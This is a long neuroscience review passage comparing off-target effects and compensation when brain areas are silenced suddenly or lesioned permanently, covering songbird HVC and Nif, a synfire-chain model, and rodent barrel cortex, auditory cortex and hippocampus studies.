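The change was small, and the researchers plot it on a scale that runs to 10 per cent. The comparison of syllables understandably missed it, since a 100-millisecond syllable that stretches by 3 per cent grows by 3 milliseconds, or between two and three cells on the chart. But HVC is supposed to control tempo, so a lasting change in tempo deserves some weight. Perhaps HVC was still recovering and would have caught up in another week. Poole and colleagues found that cutting HVC in half also slowed the song, and that this wore off within days. Or perhaps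 Nif's input normally gives HVC a small push that other sources don't fully replace, in which case Nif makes a modest contribution to adult song after all. Observing the birds for longer would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

The number of unfinished motifs also rose after one-sided lesions, but only on the first day. After two-sided lesions, the birds did not leave significantly more motifs unfinished than before (P = 0.07), though by then they had had two days to recover.

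### An earlier test in adults that found little

The muscimol result in adults conflicts with that of an earlier study, Naie and Hahnloser's *Regulation of learned vocal behavior by an auditory motor cortical nucleus* (2011), which also silenced Nif reversibly. In juveniles, the song fell back to subsong, as it did in the 2016 study. In adults, according to Otchy and colleagues, the drug had no obvious effect on the song's structure.

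Accounts of the adult result differ. *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird* describes a disruption in adults that lasted hours to days and made their syllable order less consistent, citing Naie and Hahnloser, Cardin's lesions and Otchy's experiments. Both accounts could be right if the syllables kept their sound while their order became less reliable. Neither describes a disruption comparable to the collapse that Otchy and colleagues saw.

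Otchy and colleagues call the earlier conclusion tentative because they were unsure how much drug the adult birds had received. An injection that reached only part of Nif could well have a mild effect, as the small electrical lesions did. Their own injections all severely degraded the song, and they confirmed each one's position with dye, so I would give their result more weight if the choice were simply between the two.

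Age is another possible explanation. *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression* suggests that Nif's contribution to song changes as a bird matures. Otchy's finches were 92 to 205 days old, the youngest barely adult, and the 2016 study used juveniles. If HVC comes to depend less on Nif with age, silencing Nif should do less harm in older birds. The published age range can't settle this because it covers all 27 of Otchy's finches, and the ages of the five muscimol birds aren't given separately.

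### How firmly the recordings support an off-target effect

The songbird experiments showed two things that the rat experiments had not. A permanent lesion of Nif damaged the song in the first hours, as the off-target explanation predicts, and HVC's activity fell and lost its usual pattern over the same period. Larger lesions disturbed HVC's activity more, and both this disturbance and the damage to the song faded over days without any repair to Nif. Because the researchers did not touch HVC itself, this evidence of an off-target effect is as direct as any from the 2015 experiments.

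The evidence is limited because the researchers did not observe everything in the same birds. They recorded from HVC only after one-sided lesions. They saw song almost completely collapse only under two-sided muscimol, when they were not recording from HVC. And they saw song return after the complete, two-sided loss of Nif only in birds that had been silent for the crucial two days. The most natural explanation is that muscimol on both sides affects both HVCs in the way an electrical lesion affected one. Hahnloser and Fee showed in 2007 that Nif drives bursts of HVC activity during sleep, which makes this explanation more plausible. But recording from HVC during muscimol, in a bird that later lost Nif on both sides, would have tested it directly.

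HVC may have recovered just by regaining its balance, or another of its inputs may have taken over a job that Nif used to do. The 2016 study concludes that singing acutely requires drive from Nif, but that the song system can compensate once Nif is permanently lost. Otchy and colleagues report nearly the same findings and call Nif's role in adult song permissive. The two studies differ on whether HVC uses any information from Nif's bursts at the start of syllables.

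Later work on adults favours the permissive reading. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), Trusel, Zuo and colleagues found that destroying Nif along with two of HVC's other inputs caused only a temporary decline in song, and that exciting Nif's axon endings in HVC with light left the song unchanged.

Nif matters more while a bird is learning its song. *An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables* notes that silencing Nif while a juvenile listens to its tutor interferes with the imitation. Rats similarly needed motor cortex to learn their lever sequence. The paper also cites work in which Nif lesions affected syllable order, so Nif's role in song may not always be purely permissive.

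Practice could have helped the four birds with HVC recordings recover, because they sang within hours of their lesions and kept singing throughout recovery. Only the birds with two-sided lesions show that a song can come back after days without singing, and there are no HVC recordings from those birds.

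## How could the song return without practice?

Finches that lost Nif on both sides sang their old songs two days later, without having sung in between. Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC's neurons had adjusted their own excitability until the nucleus could produce the song without Nif's input. They built a computer model of HVC to test whether this adjustment would be enough.

### How neurons regulate their own activity

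A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane rises to a threshold. How often it fires depends on the strength of its inputs and on properties of the cell itself, such as how easily charge leaks out through the membrane. Homeostatic regulation can adjust both, according to *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025). It makes a neuron easier to excite after unusually low activity and harder to excite after unusually high activity.

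In Hebbian learning, a standard account of how brains store associations, the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active at once, so what a circuit learns depends on which neurons fire together. Homeostatic regulation depends only on each neuron's own level of activity. It can therefore continue in a silent bird, without feedback on whether the song sounds right.

For the same reason, raising the excitability of HVC's neurons can't teach a bird a song. If destroying Nif had erased the song, this change would have brought back activity but not the motif. In the off-target explanation, the connections among HVC's neurons still hold the sequence, and the neurons only lack the excitation to pass it along.

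A song that has changed through learning does not come back so easily. In *Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird*, researchers played bursts of white noise whenever the pitch of one syllable fell on the wrong side of a threshold, and the birds learned to shift that pitch. The researchers then stopped the noise and muted the birds. One bird had reversed only about 27 per cent of the pitch change while muted, and the birds needed practice to return fully to the old pitch. The finches without Nif needed no practice, which suggests that they had never lost the learned song.

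### A chain of 1,200 neurons

Otchy and colleagues simulated 1,200 neurons in 80 groups of 15. Each neuron excites all 15 neurons in the next group, so when one group fires together, it sets off the next. Theorists call this a synfire chain. One run down the chain represents one motif, and the researchers started each run with a 5-millisecond pulse of current to the first group.

The voltage of each neuron follows this equation, in which every current is per square centimetre of membrane:

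C × dVᵢ/dt = −g × (Vᵢ − E) + Sᵢ(t) + Nᵢ(t) + σ√τ × ηᵢ(t)

Here Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, t is time, and dVᵢ/dt is the voltage's rate of change. C is the membrane's capacitance (1 µF/cm²), which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards its resting value E (−60 millivolts) with a strength set by the leak conductance g (0.1 mS/cm²). Sᵢ(t) is the current from the previous group and Nᵢ(t) is the current from Nif. The last term is random noise, where ηᵢ(t) is white noise, which is unrelated from one instant to the next, σ (200 nA/cm²) sets the noise's size, and τ is a time constant of 10 milliseconds.

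When the voltage reaches −50 millivolts, the neuron fires a burst of four spikes, 2 milliseconds apart. After a 4-millisecond pause its voltage resets to −55. Each spike sends current into every neuron of the next group:

Sᵢ(t) = W × Σ e^(−(t − s)/5 ms)

The sum runs over the times s of all spikes that the previous group has fired so far. W (87 nA/cm²) is the connection strength, and the current from each spike fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.

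Every neuron also receives its own slowly varying input from Nif. The researchers generated these inputs at random (mean 97 nA/cm², standard deviation 53 nA/cm²) and reused the same ones in every run. Because the inputs are random, they carry no information about when a neuron should fire. The researchers therefore built the model on the assumption that Nif is permissive, so the model can't be evidence that the real Nif is.

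### Why a small loss stops the song

The next three paragraphs use the published parameters to estimate how much the simulated neurons depend on Nif. Otchy and colleagues do not report the resulting figures.

A steady current raises a neuron's voltage by the current divided by the leak conductance. The mean Nif input is 97 nA/cm² and the leak conductance is 0.1 mS/cm², so Nif normally raises the voltage by 0.97 millivolts. This is about a tenth of the 10 millivolts a resting neuron needs to reach threshold.

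The previous group supplies the rest. If all 15 of its neurons burst together, the equation without noise gives a peak rise of about 12.4 millivolts, and the rise shrinks in proportion if fewer neurons burst. With the average Nif input, 11 of the 15 are enough to bring a neuron in the next group to threshold, but without Nif it takes 13. Noise alone moves each neuron's voltage by about 1.4 millivolts (one standard deviation), which is more than Nif contributes. Some neurons will miss the threshold by chance, and the next group then receives less current, so more of its neurons miss. A song must get through 80 groups in a row, so if each group had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the chain, 55 per cent of songs would end early.

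A neuron without Nif's input also starts about 1 millivolt lower and takes longer to reach threshold. In the noise-free calculation, activity takes about 7.0 milliseconds to pass from one group to the next instead of 6.5, so a whole run lasts about 8 per cent longer.

The full simulation, with noise and a different Nif input for each neuron, behaved the same way. When the researchers removed the Nif input, many neurons no longer reached threshold, and activity moved down the chain more slowly and often died out before the end.

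### Three ways for the chain to recover

The researchers then let the neurons adjust after each run. They tried three adjustment rules, one at a time, each changing a different property of the neuron.

| What changes | Starting value | Change after a run in which the neuron never fired | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking threshold | −50 mV | falls by 1 µV | the neuron fires at a lower voltage |
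| Leak conductance | 0.1 mS/cm² | falls by 0.1 µS/cm² | the same current raises the voltage further |
| Strength of all incoming connections | 87 nA/cm² | rises by 6.7 pA/cm² | each incoming spike delivers more current |

If the neuron fired more than eight spikes or two bursts in a run, the same property changed by the same amount in the opposite direction. Activity in between left it unchanged. Earlier experiments had found all three kinds of adjustment in real neurons.

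The threshold falls by only 1 microvolt per silent run, so lowering it by 0.5 millivolts takes at least 500 silent runs, and making up for the whole 0.97 millivolts would take about 970 (both figures are calculated from the parameters). It takes longer if the neuron still fires in some runs, because those runs don't move the threshold.

With any of the three rules, the neurons became more likely to fire, activity travelled faster, and fewer runs broke off early. None of the rules contains information about the song. The order of firing came back because the connections between the groups had stayed in place. The third rule changes connections, but it changes all of a neuron's incoming connections by the same amount, so it doesn't alter which groups excite which.

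Two of the three rules are nearly the same, which makes the agreement among all three less impressive. Strengthening every incoming connection by 6.7 pA/cm² raises the peak voltage by about 1 microvolt, which has almost the same effect as lowering the threshold by 1 microvolt. The agreement does show that the recovery doesn't depend on one particular mechanism, but we can't tell from the model which one HVC uses.

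### How the predictions fared

The model predicts that birds will cut songs short and sing more slowly just after losing Nif, and that both problems will fade. Birds with one-sided lesions showed both problems and recovered within days. In birds with two-sided lesions, only the slowing was consistent, and it had not worn off when the measurements ended.

The rules may explain that lingering slowness. They respond only to neurons that stay silent, so they don't correct a neuron that fires late in every run. A chain could therefore end up finishing nearly every song but taking slightly too long, with nothing to restore its old tempo. This follows from how the rules work, but the researchers did not report testing it.

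Otchy and colleagues chose the parameters to approximate their experimental results, so the match in effect size is not independent evidence. They also cite Cardin's 2005 lesion study when they report the slower tempo, which suggests researchers already knew of it. The model shows that a modest, uninformed adjustment would be enough to restore a song. Otchy and colleagues describe its agreement with the birds as qualitative and say they cannot exclude other mechanisms.

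### What the model leaves out

The simulated neurons adjust only after a run, and each run stands for a motif. Taken literally, the model implies that a bird that doesn't sing can't recover, yet the finches with two-sided lesions recovered without singing. To explain their recovery, homeostatic regulation would have to respond to other activity, such as HVC's steady firing between songs, which fell after the lesions and returned within hours. HVC is also active during sleep, possibly replaying the song. The researchers could have applied their rules to either kind of activity, but their simulation includes neither.

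Poole and colleagues provide better evidence that HVC can recover without practice. After they cut HVC in two, the song regained its tempo and consistency within days, even in birds that were deaf or that they had prevented from singing. Those birds could not have relearned the song by hearing themselves or practising.

The model also has no day or night, so it can't explain why the pattern of HVC's activity recovered mostly overnight while its strength recovered during the day. Otchy and colleagues link this difference to a hypothesis from Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, in which connections strengthen during waking and sleep scales them back down while consolidating memories. If that is right, HVC may need two processes, one to restore the amount of activity and another to restore its pattern. The model has only the first, and its pattern returns along with the activity because its chain is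 never damaged.

Real HVC has more parts than the model's chain. According to *Discovering plasticity rules that organize and maintain neural circuits*, the neurons that project to RA also inhibit one another through a separate population of inhibitory neurons, and HVC receives excitation from the nucleus Uva, which controls syllable onset and provides input throughout song. Losing Nif could upset the balance between excitation and inhibition, and Uva's input might partly compensate, but neither can happen in the model.

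Later experiments by Trusel and colleagues support the model's assumption that adult HVC can run the sequence without patterned input, at least from its best-described sources.

### Silencing part of HVC for good

Carlos Lois's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology has studied a harsher kind of damage, in which some neurons in HVC permanently lose their output. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), Torok, Luebbert and colleagues injected the HVC of adult finches with a virus designed to make inhibitory neurons produce part of the tetanus toxin. The toxin stops a neuron from releasing its transmitter, so the affected cells can still fire but no longer affect their neighbours.

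The song stayed normal for a day or two, until the toxin took effect, and began to deteriorate between days 2 and 5. By day 10 it no longer resembled the original. The birds first produced abnormally long syllables, then very short ones separated by irregular gaps. The old structure began to reappear around days 40 to 50, and by about day 70 the song was again very similar to the original. Birds that received a harmless virus sang normally throughout.

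In an earlier experiment (Wang and colleagues, 2024), the laboratory muted many of HVC's excitatory projection neurons, and the song came back in about two weeks. A reviewer's account of that work adds that the birds did not need practice to recover. Changes in HVC's connections appeared to bring the affected neurons back to a normal range of firing. This is the closest match to the homeostatic account, although connections were remodelled and recovery took far longer than after the loss of Nif.

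Homeostatic regulation explains recovery less well when inhibitory neurons are muted. Night-time firing in HVC rose in the first few days, as expected after a loss of inhibition, and the model's rules would correct that by making overactive neurons harder to excite. But after day 20 the firing was lower than in control birds, and it was still lower around day 70, when the song had recovered. RA changed in the opposite direction, with too little firing at first and too much later. Homeostatic regulation should bring activity back towards its usual level, but the song returned without this happening.

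Some features of HVC's activity returned along with the song. On day 5, the birds' night-time voltage swings in HVC averaged 530 microvolts, against 140 in controls. The rate of these swings returned to normal at around day 50. HVC neurons normally fire at a particular phase of a slow rhythm during the swings, and this timing became imprecise while the song was bad and recovered with it. The song may depend more on when HVC's neurons fire relative to one another than on how much they fire. However, all the night-time measurements come from silent birds, and HVC's firing during song could have been closer to normal.

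The laboratory also found three times the normal number of microglia, the brain's immune cells, in HVC while the song was at its worst. The number was back to normal by day 90. Microglia help reorganise connections between neurons in young animals. Here they might have been repairing the circuit or contributing to the damage, and the experiments don't show which.

These birds kept singing for the whole two months, so they had plenty of practice, but they don't seem to have recovered the way young birds learn. Young finches need LMAN to learn their song. Torok and colleagues destroyed LMAN in three birds before muting the inhibitory neurons, and those birds lost and regained their songs on the same schedule as the others.

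Reviewers of a later version of this study, *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, questioned some of its evidence. One objected that the team had not shown that the virus reached inhibitory neurons in HVC, or measured the loss of inhibition directly. The same reviewer asked for an analysis of syllable order, because a song with its syllables rearranged could pass the team's tests. Another pointed out that the LMAN result relied on example recordings and lacked the measurements made in the other birds. The recordings clearly show the song collapsing and returning, but the evidence that the change began with inhibitory neurons, and that LMAN plays no part, is weaker.

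These experiments also make lesion results harder to interpret. An experimenter who tested the birds only after three months would find a normal song and might conclude that the muted neurons had never contributed to it. Yet the song had been unrecognisable for weeks, and HVC seems to have reorganised itself to produce it in a new way. So a song that returns without relearning doesn't prove that the missing part was merely permissive. The case that Nif was permissive is stronger because the syllables returned within two days and, in the birds with HVC recordings, HVC's old pattern of activity returned by the third day.

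### What level do the neurons return to?

The homeostatic account assumes that neurons have a usual level of activity, or target, to return to. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026), a review of how adult brains change their connections, lists as open problems whether each neuron has its own target or the network as a whole has one, and whether the target stays the same after an injury. The opposite changes in HVC and RA could mean that the two nuclei together were holding some combined level of activity steady, or that HVC's target had moved. Recovered firing rates also don't show that the same target controls how neurons rebuild their connections.

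The review describes simulations by Lu, Diaz-Pier and colleagues (2025) that could help explain why recovery takes days in one case and months in another. The simulations combined two homeostatic processes, one that adjusts the strength of existing connections and one that makes and removes connections. After a moderate disturbance, either process could partly stand in for the other, but after a severe loss of activity the network needed both. Losing Nif might be a moderate disturbance, for which stronger responses to existing connections are enough, while muting part of HVC might be a severe one. Nobody has yet tested this in finches.

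## Does the same mismatch appear elsewhere in the brain, and does recovery there need practice?

Lever presses and birdsong are both learned movements. If suddenly losing an input disturbs brain circuits in general, the mismatch between silencing and permanent damage should also appear in touch, hearing, eye movements and memory. It does, but compensation, the main rival explanation, fits some of these cases at least as well.

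### How an animal could compensate

An animal with a lesion may relearn the task, solve it with a different cue, or switch to another circuit that could already do it. Slonina and colleagues mention the argument that recovery from a lesion indicates that the damaged area was permissive, but they are wary of it because other circuits may be able to take over from an instructive area.

If an animal recovers by relearning, recovery should take time and practice. If it switches to a new cue, it should no longer need the old one. A switch to another circuit is the hardest to tell from an off-target effect, because it could happen quickly and without practice. Damaging that other circuit in otherwise intact animals could separate the two explanations. If the circuit takes over only after the lesion, these animals should still perform the behaviour. If the off-target explanation is right, the circuit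 drove the behaviour all along, and damaging it should disrupt the behaviour.

### Feeling for a pole with one whisker

Mice sweep their whiskers back and forth to feel nearby objects. Signals from the whiskers reach barrel cortex, a part of the primary somatosensory cortex (the brain's main area for touch) where each large whisker has its own small patch of neurons, called a barrel. *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex* (Hong, Lacefield and colleagues, 2018) compared sudden silencing of this area with its removal, using the same task.

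Each mouse worked in the dark with its head held still and only one whisker left on its right side. It started each trial by holding down a lever. On some trials a motor then swung a pole within reach of the whisker, and the mouse earned water by lifting the lever within 1.2 seconds. On the others the motor swung the pole away with much the same noise, and a mouse that lifted the lever had to wait several seconds before it could try again. Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent, and trained mice scored above 74 per cent.

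For the sudden silencing, the researchers bred mice whose excitatory cortical neurons produced halorhodopsin, a protein that stops a neuron from firing when light hits it. On a third to a half of trials, light came on shortly before the pole arrived and stayed on for up to 1.5 seconds. The light blocked about 95 per cent of the excitatory neurons' spikes. The scores of ten mice fell (P = 0.0004) but stayed well above chance. The light made no difference to seven mice without the protein.

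The silenced mice had trouble with both movement and sensation. They moved their whisker more slowly and less far, pressed the pole with less force and missed it more often. When the whisker did touch the pole, the mice needed a stronger touch than usual to respond. They could still work the lever, and when they responded, they did so as quickly as before.

The researchers then removed barrel cortex by suction in 11 mice, on the side of the brain that receives signals from the remaining whisker. One day later these mice were worse at the task, but again stayed above chance. By the second session they scored as well as they had before the operation. Mice that had a sham operation, or lost barrel cortex on the other side, showed no such drop, so the surgery itself was not the cause. The researchers saw the same animals get worse and then recover, whereas nobody had observed the rats at the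 lever during the first days after their lesions.

Hong and colleagues checked for several kinds of compensation:

- The scores did not climb gradually during the first session, as they should if the mice were relearning the task, but jumped between the first session and the second.
- When the researchers cut off the last whisker, the mice fell to chance, so they had not switched to hearing or smell.
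- The mice did not make up for poorer sensation by whisking harder. Their movements and their sensitivity to touch both returned to what they had been before.
- Barrel cortex in the other hemisphere had not taken over, because removing that too, in six mice, did not bring back the deficit.

These checks make slow relearning unlikely, but they don't rule out all learning. The brain can consolidate overnight what an animal practised that day, so a mouse could have learned something in its first session that helped only in its second.

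### A rest of three days did not help

Mice might recover from a barrel cortex lesion because other circuits adjust by themselves, over a day or two, to losing its steady input. To test this, the researchers kept eight mice off the task for three days after the lesion. These mice were still impaired when they returned, and they then recovered more gradually than the mice that had gone back after one day. The two groups' lesions were about the same size, so extra damage doesn't explain the slower recovery.

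The mice therefore needed to experience the task again to recover, whereas the finches sang their old songs after two days without singing. The rested mice presumably used their whisker in their cages during the three days, but this was not enough for recovery.

This result makes practice a less useful test of relearning. Recovery without practice is strong evidence against relearning, but recovery that needs practice could come either from relearning or from a disturbed circuit that regains its balance only while it is in use. In Otchy and colleagues' model of HVC, for instance, the neurons adjust only after a run of the song. A mouse resting in its cage may not activate the circuits for the pole task in a way that lets them adjust.

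Hong and colleagues lean towards a disturbance, because the deficits were only partial and the recovery was sudden. Neurons in the deep layers of cortex fire at a high rate even at rest, and losing this steady input could disrupt the circuits beneath the cortex that receive it. They also allow that either of two routes may be enough for the task, since whisker signals reach the superior colliculus and cerebellum directly from the brainstem, and the striatum through the thalamus. Ryan, Laughton and colleagues (2022) describe the same data differently in *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance*, writing that the mice can "relearn" the task in a single day.

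In eight mice the barrel cortex lesion also injured the dorsolateral striatum, and these mice did not recover, even when the injury was very small. So the striatum seems to be necessary for the task once barrel cortex is gone. But the researchers had no group with a damaged striatum and an intact barrel cortex, so we can't tell whether the striatum had been necessary all along, as the off-target explanation predicts, or took over after the lesion.

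Randy Bruno, who led the study, suggests in Columbia University's account of it that some stroke patients might recover faster if they went back to everyday activities sooner. He and his team caution that results from rodents do not apply directly to people.

### Learning the task without barrel cortex

The researchers also removed barrel cortex from mice that had never done the task, then gave them up to 48 sessions to learn it. Five of 14 lesioned mice failed to learn, as did 6 of 17 intact mice. The mice that learned took about as long in both groups. Among the lesioned learners, those with larger lesions learned faster, if anything (P = 0.02). The 14 lesioned mice came from 29 that had surgery. The researchers excluded the rest because the lesion had missed the right barrel or gone too deep, or because the mouse could do the task without any whiskers.

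Rats without motor cortex could not master the lever task in months, but mice evidently have circuits outside barrel cortex that can both learn and perform the detection of a pole. Those circuits could in principle relearn the task, but they would have to do so much faster than in the original learning, which even intact mice sometimes failed to manage in 48 sessions. Barrel cortex may still contribute to the task in an intact mouse, even if the animal could also do it without barrel cortex.

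### Harder whisker tasks

Detecting a pole is about the simplest thing a mouse can do with a whisker. Ryan and colleagues compared it with a harder task, judging whether a pole is in a near or a far position when the whisker can reach both. To test mice almost immediately after a lesion, they put a glass window in the skull before training. Later, while the mouse was awake, they aimed a powerful laser through the window for 10 to 20 seconds, which destroyed one to two barrels, about 12,000 neurons. Most mice started the task 5 to 30 minutes afterwards.

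Seven mice that had learned to judge position scored 74 per cent the day before the lesion, 62 per cent on the day of the lesion, and still only 60 per cent two days later. Their whisker movements had not measurably changed. Lesions of the same size in visual cortex had no effect.

Seven other mice had learned only to detect the pole. Their performance fell from 87 to 83 per cent on the day of the lesion and was back to normal two days later. The drop was small, but the pattern was the same as in Hong's mice, with hardly any delay between the damage and the test.

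The two groups had lost about the same amount of the same tissue, so circuits elsewhere had lost the same input. An off-target disturbance that fades within a day or two can't explain why only one group recovered. A third group makes it less likely that the difference arose because a harder task is more sensitive to any disturbance. These mice had to report a touch by licking one of two spouts after a delay, and they scored 74 per cent before the lesion, the same as the mice that judged position. They dropped to 70 per cent and then recovered. Barrel cortex most likely supplies information about the position of a touch that the mouse can't get elsewhere.

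The mice that judged position did not improve over three practice sessions after the lesion. They began to lick whenever they felt the pole, wherever it was, and their false alarm rate rose from 29 to 70 per cent. When the researchers moved the far positions out of reach, so that licking at any touch was correct, the same mice immediately scored 89 per cent. They had kept a simpler strategy that did not need barrel cortex.

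Ryan and colleagues call the deficit permanent, which goes further than their data. The mice had needed about 13 days to learn the position task, so three sessions can't rule out that they would have relearned it in another two weeks.

Experiments on texture gave a similar result. Park, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Deep and superficial layers of the primary somatosensory cortex*, trained mice either to distinguish textures by roughness or just to detect the same surfaces. Lesions of barrel cortex impaired discrimination but not detection. Silencing particular layers with light also impaired discrimination, so this task shows no mismatch between lesions and sudden silencing. Paralysing the whiskers had little effect on performance, so the lesions probably did not impair discrimination by disturbing whisker movement.

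Other whisker tasks vary in how much they depend on barrel cortex. In *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice*, eight mice ran in the dark and used their whiskers to get over obstacles. They did this nearly as well after losing barrel cortex, and on the first day after the lesion they ran at about the same speed as before. But *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice* reports that mice judging the width of an opening needed an intact barrel cortex both to perform normally and to learn at normal speed. Rats in *Deficits in Behavioral Functions of Intact Barrel Cortex* had to reach across a gap with their whiskers before jumping it. A week after they lost barrel cortex on one side, the widest gap they would cross was 3 to 4 centimetres narrower when they could use only the whiskers that signal to that side.

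### Hearing a tone

Removing auditory cortex from a rat has almost no effect on whether it can detect a tone or tell two frequencies apart. In *Role of Mammalian Auditory Cortex in the Perception of Elementary Sound Properties*, Talwar, Musial and Gerstein (2001) suspected that this was because researchers had tested the rats only after recovery. They put muscimol on the primary auditory cortex of both hemispheres while rats did a simple listening task. The rats soon became almost unable to detect tones. Detection returned after a few hours, and the ability to tell frequencies apart returned much later.

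Talwar and colleagues interpret this as compensation. Because the drug works too quickly for the auditory system to reorganise, they conclude that the cortex normally takes part in hearing and that recovery processes protect basic hearing abilities after an injury. But their rats recovered because the drug wore off, so the experiment doesn't show how rats recover from permanent damage.

Their recordings are also consistent with the other explanation. Muscimol changed the cortex's electrical response to a tone, and the size of the remaining response was related to how poorly the rat could hear. The researchers concluded that hearing requires a critical amount of activity in auditory cortex. That could be because the activity carries information about the tone, or equally because circuits below the cortex need a certain amount of input to work properly. In the second case, auditory cortex would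 be permissive for detecting tones. Talwar's paper appeared in 2001, well before the rat and songbird results made this second reading prominent.

Muscimol on the brain's surface can also spread to neighbouring areas. In a survey by Slonina and colleagues, temporary silencing produced anything from a mild to a severe deficit in rodents' detection of sound, and surface application of muscimol was among the methods with severe effects. Their survey is also useful for comparing tasks:

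| Task | Animals | After permanent damage | During temporary silencing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting a sound | rodents | no deficit | mild to severe |
| Telling frequencies apart | rodents | none to mild | mild to severe |
| Detecting a gap in a sound | rodents | moderate | moderate |
| Telling modulated sounds apart | rodents | moderate to severe | severe |
| Locating a sound | carnivores such as cats and ferrets | severe | severe |

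The mismatch is clearest when animals detect sounds or tell frequencies apart, which they can do using a single feature of the sound. It mostly disappears when they must follow a sound over time or locate it in space, and when mice judge texture. Gap detection is an exception because both silencing and permanent damage impair it, even though the task is simple.

Lesions can also cause only small deficits in judging duration, as they can in pitch and detection tasks. In *Minimal Impairment in a Rat Model of Duration Discrimination*, Pai, Erlich and colleagues (2011) used a toxin to destroy primary auditory or prefrontal cortex in rats that judged whether a tone was long or short, and reported only minimal impairment.

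These findings don't rule out a role for practice in recovery. Most researchers tested lesioned animals some time after the operation, and rats hear sounds in their cages all day. The rats might have relearned how to listen, or their remaining circuits might have regained their balance without practice. The published comparison is consistent with both explanations.

### Moving the eyes

Relearning may also explain the recovery of eye movements. Monkeys soon recover their saccades after losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but nobody can observe that recovery without practice, because a monkey that is awake and can see moves its eyes constantly.

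Experiments on the parietal area LIP, which also takes part in eye movements, provide clearer evidence for compensation. Silencing LIP caused a bias that shrank within sessions and between sessions days apart. An off-target disturbance could also fade within a session. But if the brain had only been readjusting to a missing input, it should have had to start again each time the input came back and then disappeared. The improvement instead carried over between sessions, which suggests the subjects had learned something.

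In people, the mismatch can be reversed. Bell and Bultitude describe work on oculomotor inhibition, the ability to hold back an eye movement. Patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye field were worse at it, while magnetic pulses through the skull, meant to briefly interrupt the same area, made healthy people better at it. Compensation doesn't predict this, since it should make permanent damage less harmful than temporary interruption. The pulses may not silence the area as a drug does, and it is hard to know exactly which tissue they affect, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against either explanation.

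### Recalling an old memory

In memory research, silencing the hippocampus for two different lengths of time gave opposite results. Mice that receive a shock in a box freeze when they return to it. The hippocampus is necessary for this soon after training, but lesions or drugs that silence it weeks later leave the memory intact. Researchers long took this to mean that old memories no longer depend on the hippocampus.

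In 2011 Inbal Goshen and colleagues used light to silence excitatory neurons in CA1, one of the hippocampus's main regions, when mice returned to the box weeks after training. When the light was on only during the test, the mice failed to recall the old memory. When it was also on for the half hour before the test, making the silencing last about as long as a drug's, they recalled it normally.

Goshen and colleagues concluded that recall of an old memory normally uses the hippocampus but can shift to other structures if the hippocampus stays inactive for long enough. They also found that the anterior cingulate cortex, an area at the front of the brain, is important for recalling old memories. The mice had no chance to practise recall during the half hour, and nobody destroyed any tissue, so neither relearning nor damage can explain the difference.

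This may not be compensation, though. Silencing CA1 suddenly might disturb the cortical areas that hold the old memory, and those areas might settle down within half an hour, which would produce the same behaviour. Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017), in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, cite Goshen's result together with Otchy's as examples of how short and long manipulations may trigger different compensatory mechanisms, such as recruiting other brain areas. They also warn of off-target effects in the same passage.

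Whichever explanation is right, the result weakens a common argument for sudden silencing, that it gives the brain no time to adapt. Here the brain apparently adapted within half an hour, and muscimol acts slowly enough that adaptation may begin before the test starts. The speed of adaptation must differ between circuits, because Otchy's rats were still failing an hour and a half after their injections.

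How much of an area is silenced can also matter. Denny and colleagues describe experiments on the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. Destroying or silencing all of it often impairs the forming of a memory but not its recall. Yet silencing only the 6 to 9 per cent of its cells that were active during learning does impair recall, while silencing a similar number of other cells does not. Perhaps circuits elsewhere in the brain can support recall without the dentate gyrus but are disturbed when it sends them the wrong pattern. The cause would then be misleading activity rather than a missing input.

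Denny and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues used light to silence the 6 per cent of CA1 cells that had been active when mice received cocaine in a particular place. While the light was on, other CA1 cells that had been quiet immediately became active, and the mice later lost their preference for the place. So compensation within a circuit can begin almost at once, and it doesn't always preserve the behaviour.

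### Which explanation fits which case

| Case | How long the silencing lasted | After a lesion | Did recovery need practice? | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mice detecting a pole | up to 1.5 seconds | deficit on the first session, gone by the second | yes, renewed experience of the task | downstream disturbance, though not certainly |
| Mice judging a pole's position | not tested | deficit lasted all three sessions | practice did not help | neither: barrel cortex supplies needed information |
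| Rats detecting a tone | hours | little or no deficit, tested late | not excluded | cannot tell |
| Monkeys making saccades | temporary, with lidocaine | brief deficit | not excluded | cannot tell |
| Silencing of LIP | repeated sessions | not compared | improved with trials | compensation |
| Mice recalling an old fear | the test alone, or half an hour more | no deficit weeks after training | no chance to practise | compensation, though a brief disturbance is possible |

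The conclusion about pole detection rests mainly on how suddenly the mice recovered and how normal their whisker movements and sensitivity were afterwards. It would change if mice with a damaged striatum and an intact barrel cortex detected the pole well, since the striatum would then have to be a substitute. For the old fear memory, the missing evidence is a recording from the cortex in the first minutes after CA1 is silenced. If cortical activity collapsed and then returned before recall did, the case would look much more like that of the finches' HVC.

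## When is motor cortex needed to carry out a learned movement?

Rats without motor cortex can still press a lever in their old learned pattern, but this may not hold for other tasks. The lever task needs no finger control and no cue, and the rats had repeated one movement thousands of times. Motor cortex might be needed for a different task, and a failure under sudden silencing would then correctly show that need rather than being an off-target effect. Experiments on mice, rats and monkeys have since varied the movement, the amount of practice and the other tasks an animal has to learn.

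### Reaching for a pellet

Guo and colleagues trained mice to reach for a food pellet after a tone, grab it and bring it to the mouth, with their heads held still. The mice performed steadily after about 15 daily sessions of about 50 trials each. On fewer than a fifth of trials, the researchers silenced a patch of cortex by shining blue light through the skull for up to four seconds to excite the local inhibitory neurons.

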